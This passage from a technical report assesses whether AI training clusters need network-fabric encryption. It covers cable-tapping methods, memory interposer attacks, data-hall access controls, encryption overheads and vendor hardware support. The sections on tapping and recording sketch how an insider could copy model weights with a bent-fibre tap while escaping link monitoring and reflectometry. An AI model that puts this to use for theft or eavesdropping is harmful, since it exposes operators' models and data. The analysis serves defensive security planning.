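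Renting servers with confidential computing does not solve the problem. Under the trust assumptions that *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes for AMD's version, the customer still has to trust the hosting company not to attack the running hardware physically. The network is untrusted, so data leaving the protected memory needs software encryption such as TLS, which RDMA bypasses. A customer who connects confidential machines over a plaintext RDMA fabric therefore leaves out encryption that the design depends on.

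### How someone could tap a link

Short links between servers and nearby switches often use copper cables, which carry data as rapidly changing voltages. An eavesdropper could open a cable's shielding and attach a probe to the conductors, but at 100 Gb/s per lane, even a small probe can distort the signal enough to cause errors. It might work better to unplug the cable and insert a device that reads the signal and retransmits it.

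Traffic on optical links is easier to copy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device for inspectors to check how an operator uses its AI cluster, describes two kinds of optical splitter. One is two fibres fused together and stretched until light passes between them. The other is a small silica chip with channels for the light. Either would send part of the light to an eavesdropper and let the rest continue. Splitters don't need to decode the data, so they work at any speed, but installing one requires briefly disconnecting the link.

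An eavesdropper can tap a fibre without interrupting the link by bending it. According to *Eavesdropper localization for quantum and classical channels via nonlinear scattering* (2023), a slight bend lets several percent of the light escape, and an eavesdropper can collect it. If 5% escapes, the eavesdropper's copy has one-twentieth of the original signal's power and may need amplification.

The number of fibres an eavesdropper must tap depends on the optical module. One of the 2 km modules that *ACOS* cites uses two pairs of fibres, so a single fibre carries 400 Gb/s in one direction. The 100 m module divides the traffic into eight lanes of 100 Gb/s on separate fibres, so the eavesdropper would need several of them to recover complete packets.

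*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers taps as a way for inspectors to monitor AI clusters. It judges connections between servers, which run at around 100 GB/s, more practical to tap than chip-to-chip or memory connections, which run at terabytes per second and have less open designs. Unlike an inspector, a spy would not have the operator's permission, but both would be tapping the same signals.

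### Recording 400 or 800 Gb/s

A 400 Gb/s link can carry 4.3 petabytes per day in each direction, and an 800 Gb/s link can carry 8.6 petabytes. Recording all of that traffic for weeks would take racks of storage, which would be hard to hide.

A thief who wanted the weights would need far less. In the trillion-parameter example, one cable delivers about 248 GB of weights during a full all-gather, which takes at least 5 seconds. That much data fits in the memory of a single large server, which could then write it to disk more slowly. The thief would need:

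- a splitter or bent fibre, with an amplifier if the light is too weak;
- a receiver that can decode the signal, such as a 400 Gb/s network card or a specialised capture card;
- enough fast memory to hold a few seconds of traffic;
- software to separate the weights from other packets and put them in order.

The memory addresses in RoCE packet headers would help with the last task. InfiniBand traffic would probably be harder to record, because an ordinary adapter normally negotiates with the device at the other end before it accepts data. In sharded training, the thief could also capture packets missed the first time, because the same weights cross the network again in the backward pass.

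In the rail layout, eight taps, one on each rail, would collect almost all of the model's 2 TB, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If all eight taps were on one server, the incoming traffic would lack only the 16 GB of weights already stored there, and the server sends those out over the same links.

RAND (2024) assumes that the large size of frontier models makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. This is true if a thief has to send terabytes out through a company's monitored internet connection. But a thief with a passive tap makes the copy on separate equipment and can carry it out of the building, so the operator's network monitoring would show nothing unusual.

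The hard part of recording a training fabric's traffic is getting the equipment into the hall, powering it and keeping it hidden, or running the copied signal to another room. Good physical security makes all of that difficult, but a well-funded engineering team that managed it could record the traffic.

### Whether an operator would notice

Unplugging a cable to insert a splitter takes the link down, and monitoring software should report it. But links in large clusters fail often for innocent reasons, so a short outage followed by a normal recovery may not prompt anyone to inspect the cable.

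A bent fibre can keep working. Losing 5% of the light weakens the signal by only 0.22 decibels, less than a dirty connector can cause, so an operator watching the received power on each link could easily miss the drop.

Reflectometry is a more direct test. A reflectometer sends a pulse of light down the fibre and measures what scatters back, which shows where light is being lost. *Monitoring of Optical Networks Using Correlation-Aided Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2023) reports that this function is now widespread in optical network equipment. However, *Eavesdropper localization* found that gentle bends are hard to see with conventional reflectometry because they produce no sharp reflection. Its method, which uses light scattered by sound waves in the glass, could locate a splitter that diverted 1% of the light.

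*Experimental demonstration of scalable quantum key distribution over a thousand kilometers* (2023) detected a bend that caused about 3% loss from 1,035 km away. The researchers used a specially made reflectometer on a line they had designed without connectors. A data hall has short cables with connectors at both ends, whose reflections can hide a small loss nearby. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with one port each also has 100,000 cables between servers and leaf switches alone, so testing all of them continuously would be a large project.

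People can also look for taps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes random inspections and security cameras to catch unauthorised changes to a cluster's connections. CNSS requires technical inspections of a PDS and recommends comparing its electrical measurements with a baseline from when it was new. Such checks are manageable for a few conduits but much harder for thousands of cables bundled in trays, and encryption would make a missed tap far less damaging.

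### Cheap attacks on server memory

Tapping cables would hardly matter if an intruder in the hall could steal everything from a server just as easily. Two attacks disclosed in 2025 provide some evidence on how easy such theft is. Both defeat confidential computing with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its slot.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains the weakness that the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks both exploit. The processor encrypts data before writing it to main memory, but with the same key, identical data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. In TEE.fail, an interposer records this ciphertext, and the attacker compares it with known patterns to work out secrets. In Battering RAM, the interposer maps several addresses to the same physical location, which Intel says lets the attacker read and write protected memory.

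The hardware for a physical attack can be cheap. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, puts the cost of the attack's interposer at less than 50 euros. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their setup for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They extracted a key that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine, then used it to pass NVIDIA's confidential computing checks while running an unprotected workload.

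Both attacks place an interposer between one server's processor and its main memory, so they do not read packets crossing the fabric or the separate memory inside the accelerators. Encrypting the fabric would not stop them. The attacks could even weaken an encrypted fabric if the operator gave encryption keys to any machine that passed the compromised checks.

The attacks show that physical access to a server is dangerous, which supports the case for guarding the hall. But they take more on-site work than tapping a fibre. The attacker has to open the server and fit the interposer, which normally means shutting the machine down, and TEE.fail also requires control of its operating system. Someone tapping a fibre by bending it doesn't have to touch the server. A plaintext fabric may therefore be the easier target, particularly if the operator has already hardened its servers.

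The chip makers leave protection against physical attacks on the memory bus to whoever secures the building. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel (2025) also treats them as out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that some users have responded by checking that their machines are in secure locations. If the operator's fabric is unencrypted, one failure of physical security exposes both the servers and the traffic between them.

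### Who gets into the room

The remaining premise is that everyone with access to the cables is trustworthy. A working data hall needs technicians, electricians, cooling engineers and equipment vendors. A badge system identifies them and controls where they may go, but it can't rule out that one of them would accept a bribe.

RAND's security level 3 (SL3) is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, so an operator aiming for it has to plan for a dishonest employee. At SL4, the attackers include leading state cyber agencies, which could recruit a technician or rent space in the same building. Guards and cameras still help at both levels, but the operator also needs to limit what one authorised person can do alone.

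Thiergart and colleagues go much further in their SL5 draft. They base their facilities on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive information. The comparison below uses FedRAMP's former physical option as an example of good commercial practice:

| | FedRAMP's former physical option | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Two forms of identification | Interlocking double doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors for people following someone in |
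| Unescorted access | People with the required authorisation | Only people with the highest of five vetting grades, always in pairs |
| Intrusion detection | Guards, cameras and automated detection | Sensors on every entrance, motion detection and a required response time of 5 or 15 minutes |
| Electromagnetic leaks | No measures in the seven controls | Radio shielding and power conditioning |
| Cables leaving the controlled area | Hardened or alarmed PDS, or encryption | PDS for all weight-enclave traffic, even if encrypted |

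An operator cannot easily add the SL5 measures to an existing hall, because the walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier with no weak points where power, air and cooling enter. The draft therefore lists facility construction among the work that companies need to start years in advance.

Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to encrypt the data they exchange, even inside a physically secured data hall. Their design assumes that an attacker might still reach the connections between chips.

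## What encryption costs in throughput and latency

Operators who doubt that guards can protect every cable may still leave the fabric unencrypted because they expect encryption to slow training. Whether it does depends mainly on where the cipher runs. Traffic normally can't use RDMA's direct path if it is encrypted in software, but it can with inline encryption, which runs the cipher in dedicated circuits that packets already pass through, such as those in a NIC.

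### How AES-GCM encrypts a packet

The usual cipher on fast networks is AES-GCM. MACsec, NVIDIA's confidential computing, and most recent installations of IPsec use it. AES uses a secret key to turn one 16-byte block into another. GCM applies AES to a whole packet and adds a tag that exposes tampering.

Suppose accelerator A sends accelerator B a 4,096-byte piece of a gradient, which makes 256 blocks. Their NICs share a key.

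1. A's NIC picks a 12-byte number that it never reuses with that key and attaches a 4-byte counter. Raising the counter by one each time gives 256 different counter blocks.
2. The NIC encrypts every counter block with AES. The output, called the keystream, looks random to anyone without the key.
3. It combines the keystream with the gradient by XOR, which flips a bit of the gradient wherever the keystream has a 1. If a byte of the gradient is 01100101 and the matching keystream byte is 11010010, the encrypted byte is 10110111.
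4. It calculates a 16-byte tag. Starting from zero, it adds an encrypted block, multiplies the result by a secret value *H* derived from the key, and repeats this for every block. The arithmetic is of a special kind in which results always fit in 16 bytes. The calculation can include packet headers that stay readable. One last AES output masks the total.
5. B's NIC produces the same keystream and applies XOR again, which restores 01100101. It also calculates the tag for itself and drops the packet if the two tags differ.

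No counter block depends on another or on the gradient, so a chip can encrypt many of them at once, even before the data arrives. The tag is harder to speed up. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, describe it as serial, because each multiplication needs the previous result. The algebra offers a way round this. For four encrypted blocks, and leaving out the headers and the final mask, the calculation comes to

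*C*₁*H*⁴ + *C*₂*H*³ + *C*₃*H*² + *C*₄*H*

A circuit that has stored the powers of *H* can work out all four products at the same time and add them.

A 400 Gb/s link carries 3.125 billion 128-bit blocks per second in each direction. AES encrypts each block in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, or 14 with a 256-bit key. If a chip gives each round its own pipeline stage, it can accept a new block every clock cycle. At 1 GHz, one pipeline handles 128 Gb/s, so four in parallel can keep up with one direction of the link. Each block takes 10 or 14 cycles to come out, which adds a short delay but does not reduce throughput.

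### Extra bytes in every packet

MACsec encryption uses extra link bandwidth because it adds 24 or 32 bytes to each frame, though the payload stays the same size. The authentication tag takes 16 bytes, and a header that identifies the key and numbers the packet takes 8 or 16. Together they add 0.6% to 0.8% to a 4,096-byte payload and 9% to 13% to a 256-byte one.

IPsec can protect the whole route from NIC to NIC. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) notes that the operator configures it at the network layer, so applications need not change. In transport mode, the leaner form, IPsec with AES-GCM adds 36 bytes to these packets: an 8-byte header, an 8-byte initialization vector, 4 bytes of padding and trailer, and a 16-byte authentication tag.

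A RoCE packet already spends about 82 bytes on headers, checksums and the gap that Ethernet leaves between frames. Counting those gives the share of useful throughput that encryption takes away:

| Payload | Bytes on the cable, unencrypted | Throughput lost with MACsec | Throughput lost with IPsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bytes | 4,178 | 0.6–0.8% | 0.9% |
| 256 bytes | 338 | 6.6–8.6% | 9.6% |

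RoCE allows payloads of up to 4,096 bytes, and large exchanges of weights and gradients can fill nearly every packet. The lower row matters to operators who configure small packets or whose jobs send many short messages.

In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model on 128 servers, each server receives about 6 TB per training step. The transfer takes 15 seconds over eight 400 Gb/s links, and IPsec would add about 0.13 seconds.

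### Delay at every step of a collective

A cipher circuit delays the first byte, and throughput figures don't capture this. The delay could matter in a collective operation, where each accelerator waits for its neighbour's data before sending its own.

*RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2025) describes a 100 Gb/s RoCE NIC built on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. An AES circuit directly in the packet path adds a measured delay of 10 clock cycles. The paper converts this to 25 ns, but 10 cycles last 40 ns at the system's stated clock speed of 250 MHz, so the figures here use 40 ns for each encryption and each decryption.

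Oracle puts the delay of an InfiniBand switch at about 500 ns. A packet that crosses a leaf switch, a spine switch and another leaf therefore spends about 1,500 ns in switches. End-to-end encryption adds one encryption and one decryption, which together take 80 ns. Link encryption does both on each of the four cables, which adds 320 ns in total.

Some hardware places its cipher engine outside the data path, so a processor has to send data to the engine and collect the result. *TurboRetry* (2026) measured this on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own Arm processor, and found that a call from that processor to the card's AES-GCM engine takes less than 2 microseconds (µs). One call at each end would add as much as 4 µs, fifty times the delay of the inline circuit.

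A ring all-reduce among *N* accelerators takes 2(*N* − 1) steps. A tree all-reduce sums the data upwards through pairs and sends the total back down, which takes about 2 log₂ *N* steps. The table assumes that every step crosses three switches:

| | Ring, 128 | Tree, 128 | Ring, 1,024 | Tree, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 254 | 14 | 2,046 | 20 |
| Delay in switches | 381 µs | 21 µs | 3,069 µs | 30 µs |
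| Added by inline end-to-end encryption | 20 µs | 1.1 µs | 164 µs | 1.6 µs |
| Added by inline link encryption | 81 µs | 4.5 µs | 655 µs | 6.4 µs |
| Added by separate engine calls | up to 1,016 µs | up to 56 µs | up to 8,184 µs | up to 80 µs |

The inline rows understate latency because the Zurich circuit produces no authentication tag. A receiver that checks the tag before releasing a packet must wait for the last byte. For a 4,096-byte payload at 400 Gb/s, this wait adds up to 82 ns per decryption, which would roughly double both inline rows.

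The added 20 µs matters more when the ring carries less data. With 128 accelerators and a 1 GB gradient, each accelerator sends 1.98 GB, which takes 40 ms at 400 Gb/s, so end-to-end encryption adds 0.05%. With a 1 MB gradient, sending takes 40 µs and the switches account for most of the total time. End-to-end encryption then adds about 5%, and link encryption about 19%. Communication libraries can use a tree instead of a ring for small messages, which shortens the whole operation.

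If the model in the trillion-parameter run has 100 layers, and each needs two gathers and one reduce-scatter, there are 300 operations of 127 steps each. Data transfer takes 15 seconds. Inline end-to-end encryption adds a total delay of 3 ms, link encryption 12 ms, and separate engine calls up to 152 ms. When messages are large and the cipher is inline, the extra bytes slow training more than this delay does.

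### When computation hides the cost

Training software fetches the next layer's weights while the accelerators compute the current layer. If the computation takes 100 ms and the transfer takes 80 ms, a 1% longer transfer doesn't lengthen the training step, because it still finishes before the computation. If the transfer takes 120 ms, the accelerators are already waiting for it, so a 1% increase adds 1.2 ms to the step.

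For the trillion-parameter model, a rough estimate puts each step's computation at 23 seconds, longer than its 15 seconds of transfers. This assumes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, 4 million tokens per step, and 1,024 GPUs that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second. Most of the transfer time, including the 0.13 seconds that IPsec adds, can therefore overlap with computation.

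A mixture-of-experts model that uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token needs about 2.3 seconds of computation per step, but full sharding still moves all the weights. Transfers would then determine the step time, and encryption would add almost the full 0.13 seconds, which is still under 1% of the step.

Some exchanges overlap with little computation, so most of their delay adds to the training time. In tensor parallelism, the next calculation often depends on the result of the all-reduce, and in expert parallelism the experts cannot start until their tokens arrive. The first gather and the last gradient exchange of a step also overlap only partly with computation. Encryption is most likely to slow a run that relies on many small exchanges of this kind, particularly if they cross between servers.

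### Tests in software, NICs and switches

Heer and colleagues compared their inline circuit with encryption on a server's 16-core processor. The inline circuit filled the 100 Gb/s link. Using the standard OpenSSL library, all 16 cores reached about 29 Gb/s (3,600 MB/s) on gigabyte-sized transfers and much less on smaller ones. Part of the gap arose because the test had the processor repeatedly check whether data had arrived before starting work.

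The comparison also favours the circuit because it runs AES in ECB mode, which encrypts each block separately without a counter. An operator should not protect a model this way, because identical blocks of data give identical encrypted blocks, leaving patterns visible, and there is no tag to detect tampering. GCM needs more circuitry, and the simple AES core already takes up more of the FPGA's logic than the entire RDMA stack, though still only about 5% of the chip.

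Newer processors encrypt much faster. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the ceiling for AES-GCM on a recent Intel Xeon at about 13.9 GB/s per core. At that rate, a server with eight 400 Gb/s links would need 29 cores to encrypt what it sends and another 29 to decrypt what it receives. Large servers have that many cores, but the data would still have to detour through main memory and the processor. Encryption therefore slows training when it is done in software, mostly because of this detour.

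Encryption can slow traffic slightly or severely, depending on the path the packets take. In *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption*, Diamond (2022) tested IPsec on workstations connected through 100 Gb/s NVIDIA BlueField-2 cards. With IPsec running in the cards' hardware, RoCE traffic reached nearly 86 Gb/s, only slightly below its unencrypted speed. Ordinary Ethernet traffic on the same cards fell from 99 Gb/s to less than 5 Gb/s with IPsec, because the encrypted packets had to pass through the operating system.

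An operator can end up on the slow route by accident. In *IPSec RDMA using Bluefield-3*, a thread on NVIDIA's support forum, a user followed the instructions for hardware encryption and got less than 10% of the network's normal speed, while the packets still crossed the cable unencrypted. NVIDIA's support staff attributed this to a failed hand-off to the hardware. In *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*, a second user reported the same problem after following the staff's advice. Two complaints are too few to show how common the problem is, but an operator who ran such a trial could easily blame the cipher for a configuration fault.

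Heer and colleagues are less positive about NVIDIA's cards than Diamond is. They write that BlueField's cipher hardware cannot encrypt fast enough to fill the network link, based on their own preliminary tests and earlier research. An inline engine slower than its port would reduce throughput by far more than the 1% lost to extra bytes.

The weakest result comes from *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026), which tested an Intel Tofino switch programmed to encrypt RDMA packets with AES. Throughput peaked at 1.9 Gb/s with 128-byte payloads. Unencrypted RDMA reached 37.2 Gb/s through the same switch, though that test was not limited to such small payloads. With 256-byte payloads, the switch lost 18% of encrypted packets even at 0.03 Gb/s, and a version of the program for 384-byte payloads would not compile.

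The Tofino has no cipher circuits, so Bångsbo and colleagues replaced the arithmetic with lookup tables and sent each packet through the switch again for every round. One 16-byte block takes ten passes, a 128-byte payload takes 80, and a 4,096-byte payload would take 2,560. This is far too slow for a training fabric, though they consider the performance tolerable and the approach promising. The implementation also uses ECB without an authentication tag and leaves the cable from the sender to the switch unprotected. The result shows how badly encryption performs on hardware not designed for it, but an operator can learn little from it about a switch with a built-in encryption engine.

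### Confidential computing during inference

Most recent measurements of encrypted AI workloads concern confidential computing, which does much more than encrypt a network. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, it encrypts traffic between processor and GPU, the commands the processor sends, and traffic between GPUs over NVLink. Its total overhead is therefore an overestimate of the overhead from encrypting a fabric alone.

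Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same jobs with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-tuned inference lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput. A small model on a single GPU lost 34% to 39% with unmodified software, even though it exchanged no data with other GPUs.

That loss came from copying the result from the GPU to the processor after each new token. Normally the software can prepare the next token during the copy, but under confidential computing the copy blocks the software and leaves the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread, along with other changes, brought the single-GPU loss below 1%.

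Each command to the GPU also took about 12 µs longer. Asad and Grunseid worked out that a typical serving program issued about 185 commands per token step, which accounted for the 2.28 ms they measured. The cipher itself used only 0.5% of processor time.

Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs reduces throughput further. A mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters lost 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, where each all-reduce involves twice as many GPUs. The loss rose to 14% when answers were short, because processing the prompt requires heavy communication and that overhead was spread over fewer output tokens.

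Vendors' own figures for the slowdown vary widely. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, throughput falls by 1.0% to 7.5% on Blackwell Ultra GPUs with software that NVIDIA helped to optimise. Verma and Drean (2026) of Tinfoil, which sells private inference, report in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the time between tokens grew by about 1% to over 100%. The largest increase was for a single user on eight GPUs with unadapted software, a setup that leaves very little computation to spread the fixed overhead over. None of these inference tests used a network between servers.

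### Confidential computing during training

Encryption slows training more. Asad and Grunseid report an overhead of 10% to 13%, except in one run with 8-bit arithmetic, which took 24% longer. Verma and Drean report throughput losses of 18% to 32%, which aren't directly comparable because a job that loses 32% of its throughput takes 48% longer. The table converts all the results to added time per training step.

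| Test | GPUs | NVLink traffic when protected | Training job | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | Encrypted | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | Encrypted | Same model, 8-bit | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | Encrypted | 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Encrypted | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 27% |
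| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Encrypted | Llama 3.3 70B, adapter only | 42% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Plaintext | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Plaintext | Gemma 4 31B, adapter only | 48% |

Adapter training updates only a small set of added weights. It involves less computation but much of the same coordination, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step.

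The two teams disagree about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Their separate NVLink test supports a substantial effect, with all-reduce bandwidth falling from 185 to 156 GB/s. That is a 16% drop, although their table lists it as 10%. The lower bandwidth could explain the entire 13% increase in step time only if all-reduces took up about 70% of an unencrypted step. This is conceivable with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, but there may be another cause.

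Verma and Drean compare Blackwell with the H200, a GPU from NVIDIA's older Hopper generation. Hopper's NVLink traffic stays unencrypted "due to performance considerations", according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of that generation. Yet small exchanges between protected H200s took 9 to 13 µs longer than normal, nearly the same as the 10 to 15 µs on Blackwell. Large transfers kept 94% of their bandwidth on the H200 and 89% on Blackwell.

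The delay also appears on unencrypted links, so link encryption cannot explain it. Verma and Drean suspect the GPU's security firmware, which seems to do some fixed work before each exchange. The training results also suggest a cause other than link encryption, but they are weaker evidence because the two generations were used to train different models. Blackwell's encrypted mode also does without arithmetic inside the NVLink switches, which adds to the overhead. The training overhead from the cipher itself is therefore probably well below the totals in the table.

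An older study by Lee and colleagues reported much larger slowdowns, which also need careful interpretation. Confidential training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for protected training across several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own AES-GCM encryption programs, which took up processing capacity on the same GPUs as the training. GPT-2 XL also processed only one example at a time on each GPU, which left little computation to overlap with the encryption.

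In a ring all-reduce across *N* GPUs, each GPU performs 4(*N* − 1) cryptographic operations, because every step involves an encryption and a decryption. With four GPUs and 142 all-reduces per training step, GPT-2 XL needed 1,704 operations per GPU in each training step. Grouping the gradients into larger batches cut the slowdown from 41.6 times to about 3 times. A tree all-reduce took 1.81 times as long as a ring in the tests, because the GPUs in the middle had to encrypt and decrypt more data while the others waited. An inline engine that keeps up with its link would avoid that bottleneck.

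Lee and colleagues' software made training on eight GPUs 16 times slower on average. Asad and Grunseid found a slowdown of 11% to 24% on eight Blackwell GPUs. The two studies used different models, but the gap is so large that the earlier result is best read as a measurement of software encryption.

### Encrypted training between servers

All of these training tests ran on one server. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential computing could slow training much more on a cluster because it currently blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so a NIC cannot read from GPU memory. The data has to go from the GPU to the processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU. They measured about 10 GB/s for the encrypted connection between processor and GPU, a fifth of what one 400 Gb/s port can carry.

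In the trillion-parameter example, eight GPUs at 10 GB/s each would bring 80 GB/s into a server. The 6 TB the server needs per step would take 75 seconds to arrive instead of 15, far longer than the 23 seconds of computation. That estimate is optimistic because it leaves out encryption on the network itself. A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU and NIC exchange data directly inside the protected environment, but it was not yet available on Asad and Grunseid's system.

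An operator who only wants to encrypt the fabric can leave confidential computing off. The NIC then keeps its direct path to GPU memory and encrypts packets as they leave. If the NIC's cipher engine runs at the full speed of the port, the calculations here suggest that a run with large messages would slow down by less than 1%, often imperceptibly. That would fit AWS's claim that encrypting its fabric does not reduce performance.

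There appears to be no public comparison of the same training run across many servers with fabric encryption on and off. Such a comparison would have to include conditions that calculated estimates leave out, such as network congestion, key changes during a run, and a single slow NIC delaying every other accelerator in a collective operation.

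## Which fabric hardware can encrypt, and at what speed

Those estimates assume a NIC with a cipher engine as fast as its port. An operator without one has a good reason to leave the fabric unencrypted. But "the hardware can't encrypt" can mean that the network standard defines no encrypted packet, that the installed device has no cipher engine, or that the engine can't handle RDMA traffic at full speed. A new card can supply a missing engine or replace a slow one, but it can't add an encrypted packet to the standard.

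### InfiniBand

MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames, while IPsec and Google's PSP encrypt IP packets. None of these protocols applies to native InfiniBand traffic, which has its own packet format, and InfiniBand's own keys only control access. The ConnectX-8, a recent NVIDIA NIC, works with either InfiniBand or Ethernet. NVIDIA states in the manual that the card complies with version 1.7 of the InfiniBand specification but describes no encryption for InfiniBand packets, probably because the specification defines none.

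The ConnectX-8 card has a cipher engine. NVIDIA marks all four ConnectX-8 models it lists as supporting "crypto", and three of them default to 800 Gb/s InfiniBand. An operator could switch such a card to Ethernet, as two 400 Gb/s links, and encrypt with IPsec, but would also have to replace every InfiniBand switch in the fabric with an Ethernet one.

Operators committed to InfiniBand are right that their fabric hardware can't encrypt traffic, though the reason is that InfiniBand lacks a protocol for it. The accelerators could encrypt the data before passing it to the NIC, but that takes computing time away from training.

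### RoCE

RoCE packets are IP packets inside Ethernet frames, so MACsec, IPsec and PSP can all protect them if the NIC encrypts in hardware.

NVIDIA's *IPsec Packet Offload* lists the cards that can encrypt RoCE traffic with IPsec: BlueField-2, ConnectX-6 Dx, ConnectX-6 Lx and ConnectX-7. The list excludes the plain ConnectX-6, which NVIDIA put in its DGX A100 servers in 2020. Even for the listed cards, the operator must have bought a version with cryptography enabled and must run Linux kernel 6.6 or later.

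NVIDIA warns that BlueField-2 and ConnectX-6 Dx, which have encryption engines, may limit bandwidth for applications that need 100 Gb/s or more and send much of that traffic through IPsec. It gives no such warning for ConnectX-7, which supports ports of up to 400 Gb/s, but that is weaker evidence than a measurement of its IPsec throughput.

MACsec support arrived later. NVIDIA's *MACsec Full Offload* lists the ConnectX-7 as the first card that can do all MACsec processing in hardware, and describes the feature as "supported at alpha level only". Few operators would rely on alpha software for a training run that costs millions of dollars.

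An operator can also lose hardware-accelerated encryption by bonding ports, an ordinary network setting that combines two ports so that traffic continues if one fails. NVIDIA's *Unsupported Features* (2026) lists hardware acceleration of IPsec and MACsec over bonded ports as unsupported in version 2.9.4 of its DOCA networking software.

NVIDIA advertises that its recent NICs encrypt at up to 800 Gb/s, and says traditional network encryption often struggles beyond 100 Gb/s. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) lists "line rate network encryption" among that card's features.

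NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about which encryption protocols the ConnectX-8 supports. NVIDIA's September datasheet (2025) lists IPsec, MACsec and PSP, as does the manual for a version of the card with a different connector. The main manual lists only IPsec and PSP under cryptography, but its list of Ethernet standards includes IEEE 802.1AE, which is MACsec. NVIDIA's December firmware notes (2025) list both IPsec and MACsec engines on the card. The chip almost certainly has the MACsec circuits, but an operator would need to ask NVIDIA how well the company supports them.

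The ConnectX-9 is used in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, which give each GPU 1.6 Tb/s of network bandwidth over two 800 Gb/s connections. NVIDIA says the card's IPsec and PSP acceleration can secure traffic between GPUs. It also lists encryption speeds of 400 Gb/s for BlueField-3 and 800 Gb/s for BlueField-4, equal to each card's full bandwidth. Heer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about BlueField's cipher hardware in preliminary tests.

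NVIDIA's figures don't include the packet size or the number of other machines the card was exchanging data with. Resolving the disagreement would require a test that varies both. AWS's encrypted fabric shows that an operator that designs its own network hardware can make encryption the default.

### Ethernet switch ports

Encrypting from NIC to NIC needs no special support from the switches, but MACsec on every link requires each switch port to have its own cipher circuits.

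At the same clock speed, a switch needs far more cipher circuitry than a NIC to encrypt at full bandwidth. One AES pipeline running at 1 GHz handles 128 Gb/s, so an 800 Gb/s NIC needs seven for each direction. NVIDIA's Spectrum-4 switch chip has 64 ports of 800 Gb/s, or 51.2 Tb/s in total, and would need 400 for each direction. Spectrum-6, with 128 such ports, would need 800. A faster clock would reduce the number of pipelines needed in both the NIC and the switches.

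Marvell's *MACsec is moving to the module in scale-across networks* explains that companies have typically built MACsec for long-distance networks into the switch chip, where space is very limited. Marvell sells an alternative that puts the cipher in the optical module, the plug-in device that converts a switch port's electrical signals to light. Fibre Systems' *Marvell launches new 1.6T ZR+ coherent transceiver module for AI DCI* (2026) describes a 1.6 Tb/s version with built-in MACsec for connections between data centers.

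Encryption support is harder to establish for the short links inside a hall. NVIDIA's comparison of Spectrum-4 and Spectrum-6 covers bandwidth, signalling and connectors but not MACsec. An operator planning link encryption can't tell from a port's speed (400 Gb/s, 800 Gb/s or 1.6 Tb/s) whether it has a cipher engine, and would have to confirm support for each switch model and port type.

### NVLink and other scale-up links

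Hopper GPUs send NVLink traffic unencrypted, but Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts it at or near full speed, according to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

Software support came later than the hardware. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA offered general support for confidential computing on the B200, a Blackwell GPU, but only with one GPU per virtual machine. A forum user who tried eight found that NVLink didn't appear at all. According to a later post, eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on a newer driver.

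NVIDIA now supports encrypted NVLink across up to eight GPUs in its HGX B200 and B300 servers. Its GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks, which each join 72 Blackwell GPUs, are not in NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list of hardware for running containers (packaged applications) under confidential computing. NVIDIA might support the racks in another configuration, since its 2024 announcement with Amazon included NVLink encryption for GB200.

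NVIDIA's next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack, including 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system encrypts data across these connections. This brings NVIDIA closer to meeting the SL5 draft's requirement for encryption between accelerators, but only inside one rack. A run on 1,024 GPUs would need at least 15 racks, and the NICs would have to encrypt the traffic between racks.

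The table gives the published support for each product, with dates for the documents that have them.

| Hardware | Bandwidth or size | Published encryption support | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-6 | Up to 200 Gb/s | No IPsec offload | NVIDIA IPsec guide |
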